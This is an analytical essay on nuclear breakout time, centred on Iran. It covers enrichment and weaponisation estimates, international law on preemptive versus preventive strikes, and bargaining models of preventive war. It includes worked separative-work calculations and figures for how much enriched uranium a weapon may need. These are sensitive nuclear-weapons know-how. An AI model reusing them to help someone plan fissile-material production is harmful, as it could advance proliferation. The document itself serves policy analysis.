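# Nuclear breakout time and the temptation to strike first

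## What breakout time is and why rivals watch it

Breakout time is the time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade material for one nuclear weapon after deciding to do so. Every country has one, as the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) points out, but the term comes up mostly in arguments about Iran. It became a political yardstick during the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal, which limited Iran's enrichment so that producing the material would take at least a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports that Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the US National Security Council during the talks, later said a year was chosen because other governments would need about that long to organise a response.

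Rivals compare breakout time with response time, the total time they need to detect a breakout, decide what to do and carry out a strike. A breakout time of a year leaves room for inspections, sanctions and debate. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put Iran's breakout time at probably less than a week, which may leave room for none of these.

A weapons programme may be most dangerous to the state that runs it partway through, when it is advanced enough to frighten a rival but still exposed to the rival's bombs. In *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, Eric Brewer (2026) calls this the "window of vulnerability". Attacking a state that already has nuclear weapons is very risky. The attacker would normally need to be able to destroy all of them, according to *Striking First* (2006), a RAND Corporation study of attacks that states launch in anticipation of a threat. Attacking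 a state that is decades from a weapon makes little sense, because the attacker can usually strike later if diplomacy fails.

A state inside the window can still signal to its enemies that an attack, or even heavy pressure, would push it to build the bomb. Scholars call this latent deterrence, and the threat becomes more believable as breakout time shrinks. A short breakout time may therefore discourage a rival from attacking, even as it gives the rival a reason to act quickly.

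### From uranium to a weapon

A state that wants a uranium weapon starts by milling ore into a concentrate and converting that into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, according to the Arms Control Association's *Background and Status of Iran's Nuclear Program*. Centrifuges then enrich the gas by spinning it at high speed, which raises its share of uranium-235, the isotope that weapons need and that makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium. Power reactors typically use uranium with less than 5 per cent uranium-235, some research reactors use 20 per cent, and weapons use about 90 per cent. Centrifuges can produce all of these, so a civilian enrichment plant shortens a country's breakout time even if nobody there intends to build a weapon. The other route to a bomb uses plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel and which a state must separate from the spent fuel.

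Weaponisation turns the material into a working weapon. It involves making the metal parts, building the rest of the device and, for most military purposes, fitting it to a missile. Weaponisation time is separate from breakout time, though people often confuse the two. When the 2015 talks ended, US intelligence agencies estimated each at about a year for Iran. They assumed that Iran could do both at the same time, so the total was also about a year.

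Other estimates of the time to a finished weapon vary widely. A threat assessment that reached Israel's defence minister in June 2020, and then the press, estimated six months for the material and about two years for the bomb. In March 2023 Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, told Congress that Iran would need "several months" to produce a weapon, but he did not explain his assumptions.

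Rivals have decent reasons to watch breakout time, even though it ends before a state has a weapon. Producing the material is arguably the hardest step. Outsiders can also measure it, because inspectors can record how many centrifuges a plant has and how much uranium it holds. Weaponisation is easier to hide, and its progress is harder to measure.

Estimates of Iran's breakout time usually assume that it would use its declared plants, but US officials long thought it more likely to use secret ones, a path known as covert breakout or "sneakout". Neither the US government nor the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitor nuclear sites, has publicly described evidence of secret production in Iran. Still, the Congressional Research Service concludes that breakout time does not accurately measure Iran's weapons capability.

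The Arms Control Association objects that talk of breakout implies that others must stop a state before it has enough material for one bomb. Politicians can use that implication to justify an attack, the association warns, even though a single untested weapon would be of limited value to its owner. The warning about misuse is fair, but the weapon's limited value would reassure a rival less, because the rival may fear that it could not find the material again once trucks had carried it away from the plant.

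### Capability and intent

Breakout time measures one part of nuclear latency, the capacity to build nuclear weapons, whether or not a state intends to. Brewer treats latency as a spectrum. A country with uranium mines and a research reactor is near the bottom, and one with large enrichment plants, expertise in the relevant explosives and suitable missiles is near the top. A threshold state is close to the top because it has no weapon but could build one soon after deciding to. Brewer uses the term as shorthand, since there is no agreed definition of how soon that has to be.

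Hedging means deliberately keeping the option of a nuclear weapon without building one. Brewer uses Wyn Bowen and Matthew Moran's phrase for it, "latency with intent", where the intent is only to have the option. The political scientist Vipin Narang uses the term "hard hedgers" for states that have done theoretical work on weapons and can make the material for them, but even these states still need to make a political decision before they go ahead.

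Most latent states have never made that decision. Stephen Herzog's *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation "Danger Zone"* (2020) cites a count of 31 countries that had facilities for enriching uranium or separating plutonium at some point between 1939 and 2012. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and South Africa built some and gave them up, so about two-thirds of the 31 never built a bomb. The count is generous, since a single small experimental facility was enough to qualify.

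Herzog proposes that a state is most likely to build a weapon at middling levels of nuclear development. Less advanced states cannot do it, and states that have mastered the technology without building a bomb have already passed up many chances. This looks like the hump in the opening puzzle, and Brewer cites Herzog's article when he discusses the window of vulnerability. But Herzog is estimating the risk that a state will build a bomb, not the risk that somebody will attack it. Evidence for the first risk is not evidence for the second, though the two could well rise together, since a rival has most to fear from a state that is likely to go ahead.

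Iran's record shows that a state can greatly increase its nuclear capability without trying to build a weapon. Between May 2019 and June 2020, its breakout time fell from about twelve months to between three and six, while the US State Department reported that Iran was not doing the work needed to develop a weapon. In 2025, the year its breakout time was estimated at less than a week, US intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building one.

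A rival may find little comfort in a state's current intentions, because leaders can change their minds much faster than they can expand an enrichment plant, which takes months or years. The shorter the breakout time, the more the rival's safety depends on reading intentions that could change without any visible sign.

### Preemptive and preventive attack

A state makes a preemptive attack because it believes the other side is about to attack, and a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger. *Striking First* attributes preemption to the wish to strike first rather than second, and prevention to the wish to fight sooner rather than later.

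Clear cases of preemption are rare. The RAND study treats the Six-Day War of 1967 as arguably the only unambiguous one in a century. In that war, Israel struck Egypt and then Syria to avert an assault it expected from them. Preventive wars are also infrequent, but much more common than preemptive ones. German leaders had preventive motives in 1914, when they thought that a major war was inevitable and that Russia would soon be too powerful to defeat.

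The hard part of deciding on a preemptive strike is judging whether the enemy's existing forces are about to move. For a preventive strike, leaders must forecast capabilities the rival does not have yet, and they tend to judge its intentions from general beliefs about its ideology or type of regime.

By these definitions most strikes on nuclear programmes are preventive, since a state cannot be about to attack with a weapon it has not built. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor was a borderline case. The threat was long-term, but Israeli leaders believed they would soon lose their chance to remove it, so their preventive decision had the time pressure of a preemptive one. Short breakout times make such borderline cases more likely.

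Governments often prefer the word "preemptive". Washington and London used it for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which would have been preemptive only if Iraq had seemed poised to attack. Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, used it for the June 2025 strikes on Iran, as the legal scholar Michael Schmitt notes in *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (Articles of War, 2025). *Israel launches preemptive strike against Iran, defense minister says* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that Katz used it again for the attack of February 2026. But Israel's ambassador to the United Nations, Danny Danon, called the June 2025 operation a "preventative strike" when he defended it before the Security Council, according to *Are Israel's actions in Iran illegal?* (2025).

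### Why the label matters in law

The UN Charter prohibits force between states, except in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorises it. Lawyers trace the question of how early self-defence may begin to 1837, when British forces destroyed an American ship, the *Caroline*, near Niagara Falls. Daniel Webster, as US Secretary of State, answered that such an act required a necessity of self-defence "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation". Thomas Oakley, a retired US military lawyer, recounts the exchange in *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (Articles of War, 2026). On the traditional reading of this Caroline standard, a state may strike first only when an attack is imminent.

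Preemption can meet that test, unlike prevention. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic, whose analysis of the June 2025 strikes was summarised in Middle East Eye, says most of his profession considers preventive self-defence legally untenable.

Governments therefore tend to base their formal case on something else. A commentary in Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that in 2003 the United States claimed Iraq had breached a Security Council ceasefire resolution. The U.S. State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) presents the American attack on Iran in February 2026 as the latest round of a conflict already under way. According to another Just Security commentary, Israel's letter of 17 June 2025 to the Security Council referred to an "existential and imminent threat" but did not expressly invoke the right of self-defence.

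Short breakout times strain the Caroline standard because it depends on warning. An army that mobilises is easy to see, but a threshold state might finish a weapon without outsiders seeing much. In Air University's *Re-evaluating Decision Timelines and the 'Imminent Threat' Standard*, a proposed research question, US Air Force planners ask whether the standard is now obsolete and write that latent states can assemble deliverable weapons within weeks or days. For Iran, at least, published estimates give such short times only for producing the fissile material, so part of the strain comes from confusing breakout with weaponisation.

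Schmitt would judge a first strike by whether it falls in the "last window of opportunity" for defence, rather than by how soon an attack is expected. On his view, a state may strike first if its adversary has committed itself to attacking and has the capability to do so, and if the state will soon lose its chance to defend itself effectively. If any of these conditions is missing, the strike is preventive and, without Security Council approval, unlawful. Nobody claimed that Iran had a nuclear weapon when it was attacked in June 2025, so Schmitt had to stretch the test. He counted the prospect of Iran getting a weapon soon as capability, because Iran could put a finished weapon underground and out of reach. Even then, he thought lawyers could reasonably argue the case either way, partly because American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days after the attack.

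Oakley reads Webster's words as a test of necessity in which imminence is only one factor. He would allow force against a rival close to "strategic immunity", the point at which attacking it would do the attacker too much harm. He would require that the rival threaten armed attack or something equivalent, that alternatives be impracticable, and that competent intelligence show a present need to act. Terry Gill, a professor emeritus of military law, rejects this line of argument in Articles of War's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025). He argues that self-defence becomes virtually the same as preventive war once the feared attack no longer has to be reasonably near. He also finds no precedent for a right to stop proliferation by force. Even the United States considered the Osirak strike unlawful, and the quiet after Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007 reflected secrecy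 on both sides.

These lawyers disagree about whether the attack must be imminent or only the loss of the last chance to prevent it. Breakout time matters mainly to the second test. If losing that chance were enough by itself, any rival of a threshold state could claim a right to attack it solely because of its nuclear capability. Schmitt and Oakley avoid that result by also requiring a hostile commitment, which Schmitt's analysis of Iran bases largely on decades of threatening speeches and on the nuclear programme itself.

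### What each kind of evidence can contribute

No single method can settle whether short breakout times lead to attacks. Technical estimates of breakout time are the firmest evidence. For a known plant and a known stock of uranium, experts differ mainly over assumptions, such as how well the newer centrifuges work. But calculations can't reveal a hidden plant or a leader's plans.

Formal models connect capability to behaviour by specifying what each side wants and knows, then working out what each would do. Political scientists have long treated preventive war as a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because a rising state cannot credibly promise to keep it once it is stronger. Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes a model by Alex Debs and Nuno Monteiro that challenges this explanation. If a stronger rival can see a military build-up perfectly, and the build-up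 takes time to add military strength, the threat of a strike deters the build-up and no war follows. In the model, war requires some uncertainty about what the other side is doing. The model cannot show how often its assumptions hold in practice.

Researchers use statistics on many countries over many years to study whether nuclear latency brings more security or more danger. They disagree, as Brewer reports in a survey of their work. There have been few attacks on nuclear programmes, so the data are limited. States that move closer to building a bomb also tend to have dangerous enemies already, and those enemies may explain a link between latency and conflict.

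Experimenters can avoid this difficulty by inventing a crisis and changing one feature at a time, such as whether the chance to act is about to vanish. But the participants are rarely heads of government, and their choices put no lives at risk. Historical cases involve real stakes, and documents sometimes show how much time leaders thought they had left. These cases need careful reading, because a leader who has ordered a strike has good reason to say afterwards that time was running out.

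## Technical estimates: how breakout time is calculated

Analysts estimate breakout time by dividing the enrichment work a state still has to do to get the material for one weapon by the amount its centrifuges can do in a day. The inputs are the size of the uranium stockpile, its enrichment level, the number of centrifuges, the output of each, the time it takes to reconfigure them, and the amount of material the analyst assumes one weapon requires.

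### How much uranium makes a weapon

Most estimates start from the significant quantity, the IAEA's measure of how much material could make one weapon. For highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is 25 kg of contained uranium-235, so the total weight of uranium depends on the enrichment level. Lyman (2025), in *Iran can still build nuclear weapons without further enrichment*, puts one significant quantity at 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, or 41.7 kg at 60 per cent.

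People often drop the word "contained" when they cite the IAEA's figure of 25 kg of contained uranium-235. General Michael Kurilla, then head of US Central Command, told senators in June 2025 that the IAEA considers 25 kg of 90 per cent uranium enough for a simple weapon. That amount contains 22.5 kg of uranium-235, a tenth less than the IAEA's figure. FactCheck.org reproduces his statement in *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability* (2025).

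The significant quantity is also less precise than it looks. The IAEA defines it as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It includes an allowance for processing losses and is not a critical mass. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects to treating it as the minimum a bomb needs, or even as the approximate amount. The IAEA uses it to set how often inspections happen, which should be frequent enough that a state cannot divert one significant quantity between visits. A lower figure would mean more inspections and a bigger budget, so the IAEA's member states have non-technical reasons to keep the current one. The US Department of Energy already uses a lower figure for plutonium, 4 kg compared with the IAEA's 8 kg.

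Some specialists think the IAEA's figures are far too high. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed cutting the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. In *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, Lincy and Milhollin (2025) assume 20 kg of uranium per bomb before manufacturing losses and 16 kg in the finished core. The 16 kg figure comes from a bomb design that circulated on the nuclear black market. They also cite experts who think a moderately skilled team could build a bomb with 7 kg if it accepted a yield slightly below that of the Hiroshima bomb. Enrichment work is proportional to the amount of uranium produced, so the amount assumed per bomb can by itself change an estimate by a factor of three or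 more.

Using 90 per cent enrichment as the threshold is also a choice. The IAEA classes all highly enriched uranium as usable in a bomb without further enrichment. Lyman estimates that a design like the Nagasaki bomb might take about twice as much uranium at 60 per cent as at 90 per cent. Its core would be bigger and heavier, it would need more high explosive, and its yield would generally be lower. A simpler gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another, might take about 120 kg. If a state will settle for such weapons and already has enough 60 per cent uranium, its breakout time is effectively zero. Lincy and Milhollin thought Iran was unlikely to settle for them while it could reach 90 per cent so quickly, but that reasoning applied only while its enrichment plants were working.

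### The separative work calculation

Analysts measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). An enrichment plant takes in feed and splits it into a richer stream, the product, and a poorer one, the tails. The work this takes is

$$\text{SWU} = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F)$$

where *P*, *W* and *F* are the kilograms of uranium in the product, tails and feed, and each *x* is the share of uranium-235 in that stream. *V* is the value function:

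$$V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

Bernstein (2009), in *SWU for U and Me*, traces the separative work unit to an unpublished paper that the physicist Paul Dirac wrote in 1941. The value function looks bizarre, as Bernstein says, but it lets one centrifuge do the same amount of separative work per year whether it runs on natural uranium or on 60 per cent uranium. A centrifuge changes the concentration of uranium-235 in the gas, x, by a small amount proportional to x(1 − x). The function's second derivative is 1/(x²(1 − x)²), so multiplying it by the square of that change cancels x. Without this property, an analyst could not give each model of centrifuge a single output figure and add up the figures.

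Take 25 kg of uranium at 90 per cent, the usual shorthand for one weapon. Natural uranium contains 0.711 per cent uranium-235. Suppose the plant leaves 0.3 per cent in the tails. The uranium-235 going in must equal the uranium-235 coming out, so the feed is

$$F = P\,\frac{x_P - x_W}{x_F - x_W} = 25 \times \frac{0.9 - 0.003}{0.00711 - 0.003} \approx 5{,}456 \text{ kg}$$

and the tails are the remaining 5,431 kg. The work is then

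$$25 \times 1.758 + 5{,}431 \times 5.771 - 5{,}456 \times 4.869 \approx 4{,}820 \text{ SWU}$$

Now start with uranium at 60 per cent and leave 20 per cent in the tails. The feed drops to 43.75 kg, the tails to 18.75 kg, and the work to

$$25 \times 1.758 + 18.75 \times 0.832 - 43.75 \times 0.081 \approx 56 \text{ SWU}$$

A plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year would need about 50 weeks in the first case and four days in the second. Producing a full significant quantity at 90 per cent would increase every figure by a ninth.

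| Feed | Left in the tails | Feed needed | Work | Time at 5,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.3% | 5,456 kg | 4,820 SWU | 50 weeks |
| 60% uranium | 20% | 44 kg | 56 SWU | 4 days |
| 60% uranium | 1% | 38 kg | 98 SWU | 7 days |

In the last row, the plant extracts nearly all the uranium-235 from the same 60 per cent feed. This saves 6 kg of uranium but takes almost twice as long, so a state with plenty of 60 per cent uranium and little time would leave more of the uranium-235 unextracted.

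Breakout would take only four days because the state has already done nearly all the enrichment work. Making the 44 kg of 60 per cent uranium from natural uranium would have taken about 5,500 SWU, so the remaining enrichment is about 1 per cent of the total work. This is why a stockpile of 60 per cent uranium worries a rival far more than the same weight of reactor fuel.

### From the formula to a real plant

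The formula includes each centrifuge's output, and manufacturers' claims are a poor guide to it. Lincy and Milhollin credit Iran's first-generation IR-1 centrifuge with 0.8 SWU a year, based on its production record before 2016. For the later IR-2m and IR-4, they assume 4 SWU instead of the nominal 5. Iran says its IR-6 is ten times as powerful as the IR-1, which would mean roughly 10 SWU. In 2022, Iran used two cascades of IR-6s at its Fordow plant to make the feed for a set of IR-1s (a cascade is a group of centrifuges connected by pipes so that the gas becomes richer from stage to stage). Lincy and Milhollin checked Iran's claim against the amount of feed the IR-1s would consume, and calculated that each IR-6 had to be producing at least 6.6 SWU.

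These differences make a simple count of machines misleading. The 5,000 SWU plant in the example would need 6,250 IR-1s but only about 760 IR-6s. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2025) reports that in February 2025, IR-1s were more than a third of Iran's installed centrifuges but supplied about a ninth of its capacity.

By Lincy and Milhollin's figures, Iran's two main plants could together do about 130 SWU a day by May 2025, or 56 SWU in about ten hours. Published estimates were more cautious. Kurilla estimated in his statement that the first 25 kg would take roughly one week, and enough material for ten weapons would take three. Albright and his co-authors thought Fordow alone could produce the first 25 kg in less than a week.

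Real plants are slower than the arithmetic for several reasons. The value function gives the minimum work, which Bernstein distinguishes from the actual work. Cascades lose some separation whenever gas streams of different concentrations mix. Most of Iran's cascades were set up to enrich natural uranium to 5 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, operators can run the gas through the existing cascades again in batches, which can begin within days but uses the machines inefficiently. They can instead re-pipe the centrifuges into longer, narrower cascades, which takes longer to set up but works better afterwards. The gas then has to fill the machines and settle before the product reaches the right level. Centrifuges also break down, and a government may not want to commit all of them at once.

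A state that must first install centrifuges will take even longer. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites experts who think Iran could install nine cascades of IR-6s in about six weeks. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* (2025) estimates that producing the material for one weapon from 60 per cent uranium would then take another five to ten days. With Lincy and Milhollin's output figure, the formula gives a theoretical minimum of about two to four days for this step, so CSIS's estimate is between two and three times as long.

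### Material, device and warhead

Before June 2025, public estimates of how close Iran was to a bomb ranged from days to three years. Much of that spread came from people timing different things. Some estimated only how long Iran would need to produce enough material for one weapon. Others also included weaponisation, the work of turning that material into either a crude device, which would explode but might be too large for a missile, or a warhead that a missile could carry.

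In May 2024, Andrea Stricker of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Iran International that Iran would need perhaps less than seven days for the material, at least six months more for a crude device, and perhaps more than a year to put one on a ballistic missile. US officials later gave reporters their own agencies' estimates. *One U.S. report assessed Iran was 3 to 8 months from nuclear weapon* (CBS News, 2025) describes a summary written for the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the day of the American strikes, which put a nuclear device three to eight months away if nothing went wrong. *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* (Ynet, 2026) gives the pre-war American estimate as three to six months for the material and the bomb together. *Israel says Iran was racing toward a bomb* (Lillis and Cohen, 2025) reports an assessment that Iran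 was up to three years from being able to build a weapon and deliver it to a target of its choosing.

| Estimate | Material for one weapon | Crude device | Deliverable weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, reported by the Congressional Research Service | Probably less than a week | | |
| Stricker, in Iran International | Perhaps less than 7 days | At least 6 months more | Perhaps more than a year |
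| US intelligence, reported by CSIS | 1–2 weeks | | At least 3 months |
| Mossad, reported by CSIS | | 15 days | |
| US intelligence, reported by Ynet | | 3–6 months, with material | |
| US summary, reported by CBS News | | 3–8 months | |
| US intelligence, reported by Lillis and Cohen | | | Up to 3 years |

The estimates for material agree to within about a week. The other estimates differ much more, though some of the disagreement isn't real. "At least three months" and "up to three years" can both be true, since one is a lower bound and the other an upper bound. "Deliverable" is also vague, because a device too heavy for a missile might still be delivered by truck or ship.

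The fifteen-day estimate from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, is the hardest to reconcile with the others. CSIS attributes the gap to different definitions, with American analysts including the steps needed for a deliverable weapon and the Israelis asking when Iran could deploy a rudimentary one. But the other estimates for a crude device are months long. Fifteen days is barely more than the time needed to produce the fissile material, so the estimate makes sense only if Iran had the other parts of a bomb almost ready. Mossad and the Americans may therefore have disagreed about Iran's progress as well as definitions.

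If a state enriches uranium while it builds the other parts of the weapon, as American agencies assumed in 2015, the time to a finished bomb is roughly that of the slower task, plus the time to turn the gas into metal and assemble the weapon. In March 2022 a State Department official said Iran needed as little as a week to produce the material. The next month another official told the Congressional Research Service that weaponisation would take about a year on the "fastest reasonable path". When breakout time is already so much shorter than weaponisation time, cutting it from weeks to days barely shortens the time to a finished bomb.

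Politicians used the estimates for material and for a weapon interchangeably. After the June strikes the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that Iran could have made a bomb "within weeks". That fits the estimates for material and Mossad's estimate for a crude device, but none of the table's American estimates for a weapon.

### Where the errors come in

Lincy and Milhollin point out that no country has ever diverted uranium from inspected plants and rushed to build a bomb. The standard calculation therefore estimates the time needed for a route that no state has taken. A state that expects inspectors to notice and airstrikes to follow has good reason to choose covert breakout.

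They also estimate that a hidden plant with 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges, starting from natural uranium, would need at least four months to make the material for one weapon. With IR-6s it would need two and a half. The machines would fill about 32,000 square feet, twice the ice surface of a professional hockey rink, and Iran could split them between smaller sites. If Iran brought in some of its 60 per cent uranium, the time would fall to days or weeks. A rival can respond only to what it detects, so an undetected four-month breakout gives less warning than a one-week breakout at a plant full of inspectors.

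Nobody outside Iran knew how many spare centrifuges it had. Inspectors lost access to its centrifuge workshops in February 2021, and the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) states that the agency can never restore the lost record of what the workshops produced. Albright and his colleagues warn that a secret plant would need relatively few cascades of advanced centrifuges to enrich the 60 per cent stock to weapons grade.

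The stockpile figures were much more reliable. The IAEA put Iran's stock of 60 per cent uranium at 408.6 kg in mid-May 2025, up from 274.8 kg in February, an increase of roughly three weapons' worth. It relied on Iran's estimates for a small part of the total enriched uranium, mainly material still inside the plants. But inspectors had verified the 60 per cent uranium, the most dangerous material, as Iran removed it in cylinders, so it was the best measured part of the stockpile. After the June strikes, the IAEA could no longer account for the 60 per cent uranium.

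Misreading good data also causes errors. The February stock weighed 275 kg as uranium but 407 kg as uranium hexafluoride, because the gas also contains fluorine. Mistaking the second figure for the first overstates the uranium by almost half. "Up to 60 per cent" is a maximum, so Lincy and Milhollin use 54 per cent in their calculation to be safe. In the worked example, using 54 per cent would raise the work from 56 to 65 SWU and the feed from 44 to 51 kg. They say the May stock could fuel up to eight weapons, but at their own allowance of 33.6 kg of feed per weapon, it would be enough for twelve.

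Machine failures lengthen breakout estimates. About a quarter of Iran's installed capacity was not enriching uranium in February 2025, according to Albright and his co-authors, and outsiders could not be sure how well the idle machines would run. When one centrifuge crashes, it can also destroy its neighbours. Iran nevertheless planned a cascade of 1,152 IR-6s, compared with about 170 machines in its usual cascades. Failures add less time, and so reassure rivals less, when a state starts with highly enriched uranium. If half the machines in the worked example broke down, a state starting with natural uranium would need almost two years instead of one, while a state starting with 60 per cent enriched uranium would need eight days instead of four.

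The largest uncertainty is weaponisation. IAEA investigators found that between 1999 and 2003 Iran had worked on detonators, a neutron source to start the chain reaction, and fitting a nuclear payload to its Shahab-3 missile. Lincy and Milhollin see ample evidence that Iran tried to make all the parts work together, but no conclusive evidence that it succeeded. According to the Congressional Research Service, IAEA reports indicate that Iran does not yet have a viable weapon design or a suitable detonation system, and it may have too little experience of making uranium metal. In May 2025 inspectors found that metal-making equipment at Isfahan was ready to operate but contained no nuclear material.

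Other signs pointed to progress. CSIS describes reports that by March 2024 American and Israeli intelligence had found new computer modelling and detonation experiments. Later that year, US intelligence agencies dropped their statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. Analysts have no formula for estimating from such evidence how many months a bomb would take. If a state has a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, misjudging its centrifuges might shift the estimated date of a bomb by days, while misjudging its weaponisation work could shift it by months or years.

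### Is the first weapon's worth a point of no return?

The Arms Control Association doubted the value of a single untested weapon. *The 12-Day War Digestif, Part 1* (2025), a post on the military affairs blog Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle, argues that even ten probably wouldn't protect Iran. To deter Israel, Iran would need warheads light enough for its missiles, and some of them would have to survive an Israeli first strike. In the post's hypothetical scenario, Iran spreads ten warheads across five bases, and Israel destroys four of the bases. One of the two remaining missiles fails, and the other has to get past alerted air defences. Even if it gets through, Israel's retaliation ends the regime.

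North Korea seems to have deterred attack with a small and doubtful arsenal, as the post concedes. But North Korea is very hard to spy on, so its enemies could not be sure what it had. Israeli intelligence had penetrated Iran so deeply that Iran could not count on the same uncertainty.

In reply, Israel's government warned in June 2025 that Iran was fast approaching a point of no return, as Lillis and Cohen report. This argument about timing holds even if a single bomb would be a poor deterrent, as long as the material is harder to destroy once Iran has hidden it. The evidence for that is strong. According to a US intelligence summary described by CBS News, Iranian officials had discussed loading canisters of highly enriched uranium into the boots of cars and leaving them in public car parks. Lyman sees no plausible way to destroy or seize the stockpile by force without knowing where it is.

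But this reply does not explain why the line should fall at 90 per cent. Iran could hide uranium enriched to 60 per cent just as easily, and could make a cruder bomb from it. By February 2024 it had 121.5 kg of this uranium, almost three significant quantities. If the point of no return is when Iran can hide enough material for a bomb, Iran had passed it more than a year before Israel attacked. Bombing the enrichment plants could still limit Iran to fewer and heavier weapons than it could otherwise have built, but it could not ensure that Iran had no material for a bomb.

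## Formal models: why a coming shift in power can make attack rational

War destroys things that both sides want, so two states that understand each other should be able to find a settlement that leaves each better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is the commitment problem, which arises because no higher authority can make a rising state keep its promises to a declining one.

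### A worked example

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 per round to whoever holds all of it. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.8. Next round the rising state will have a nuclear weapon, and the declining state's chance of winning will drop permanently to 0.3. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize forever, and the war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 per round. The discount factor is 0.9, so a payoff next round counts for 0.9 of the same payoff today. The present round therefore carries a tenth of the total weight, and all later rounds together carry the rest.

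For the declining state, war now is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

The most the rising state can offer today is the whole prize, which contributes 0.1 × 1. From the next round on, it could get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by fighting, so it will accept no less than that, which leaves 0.4 for the declining state. The best peaceful offer is therefore worth

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.46$$

The declining state attacks, and war gives it 0.7 and the rising state 0.1. Both would do better with a permanent split of 0.8 and 0.2, but the rising state would abandon the split as soon as it had the weapon.

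If the weapon only reduced the declining state's chance of winning to 0.7, peace would be worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, and the declining state would accept it. It would attack only if its later chance of winning were going to fall below about 0.57.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives the general rule that bargaining breaks down when power shifts, within one round, by more than the two sides gain by not fighting. In this example they gain 0.2 a round. The rising state's payoff from war grows from 0.1 to 0.6, so after discounting the shift is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.44, which exceeds 0.2. In the milder case the shift is 0.08, which does not.

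The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If the declining state's chance of winning a war fell from 0.8 to 0.3 in ten equal steps, one per round, peace would be worth about 0.78 to it and it would not attack. The rising state could compensate it for each small gain in power as it came. A nuclear weapon is dangerous in this model because it delivers the whole shift at once.

### What the example takes for granted

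The figure of 0.4 depends on who makes the offers. In Powell's model the declining state does, so it can keep everything the two sides save by avoiding war. In Fearon's the rising state does. With the numbers above, the declining state would then get only its value for war after the shift, which is 0.2 in the severe case and 0.6 in the mild one. Peace would be worth 0.28 or 0.64 to it, and it would attack in both cases. So the large shift leads to attack under either rule, but the small one leads to peace only if the declining state can keep enough of what the two sides save by avoiding war.

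Neither side in the example is malicious, and each knows the other's strength and motives. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, rather than a later attack. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, trace this conclusion to the assumption that power always shifts towards the same state. In their model, either side may acquire a new weapon. The prospect of war later makes war now more likely, because keeping the peace today saves less if war is probably coming anyway.

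Fearon also points out that a rising state that expects to be attacked has a reason to prevent the attack by limiting its own growth in power, if its rival can rely on that limit. In the nuclear case, that means giving up the programme or never starting it.

### When the rising state chooses to arm

The worked example takes the weapon's arrival as given. Debs and Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), instead let the rising state decide whether to build it. They think this is more realistic because shifts in power large and fast enough to cause war usually come from military programmes. Kocher notes that the West German and Japanese economies grew quickly relative to the American one in the 1980s, but the United States never treated either as a security threat.

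With the numbers above, the threat of a strike deters a visible programme. Attacking gives the declining state 0.7 instead of 0.46 and leaves the rising state with 0.1, no more than it had before it paid for the programme. The threat works only if the declining state would carry it out. With the milder shift it would not, so the rising state could arm openly.

This changes when the rising state can build the weapon in secret. It would be tempted to do so if the declining state never attacked without evidence. But if the declining state always attacked without evidence, the rising state would have no reason to build, and the declining state would then have no reason to attack. In the only stable outcome, the rising state sometimes arms and the declining state sometimes attacks without proof, so neither can predict what the other will do.

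Better strikes can lead to more mistaken wars because they lower the level of suspicion at which attacking becomes the better choice. Leaving an unarmed state alone is worth 0.9 to the declining state, because it keeps its 0.8 chance of winning and the 0.1 that the other side saves by not fighting. Leaving a secretly arming state alone is worth 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45. An attack is worth 0.7 in either case, which is the 0.8 chance of winning minus the 0.1 that the declining state loses by fighting, so attacking is the better choice once the probability of a secret programme passes 44 per cent. If better bombers halve the declining state's losses from war to 0.05, an attack is worth 0.75 and the threshold falls to 33 per cent.

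The rising state responds to the better bombers by arming less often. If inspectors catch half of all secret programmes, it now arms 50 per cent of the time instead of 62 per cent. But the declining state still attacks just as often when it has no evidence, because that risk keeps the rising state from arming every time. The result is more wars against states with no programme, which are now the target in 67 per cent of attacks made without evidence, up from 56 per cent.

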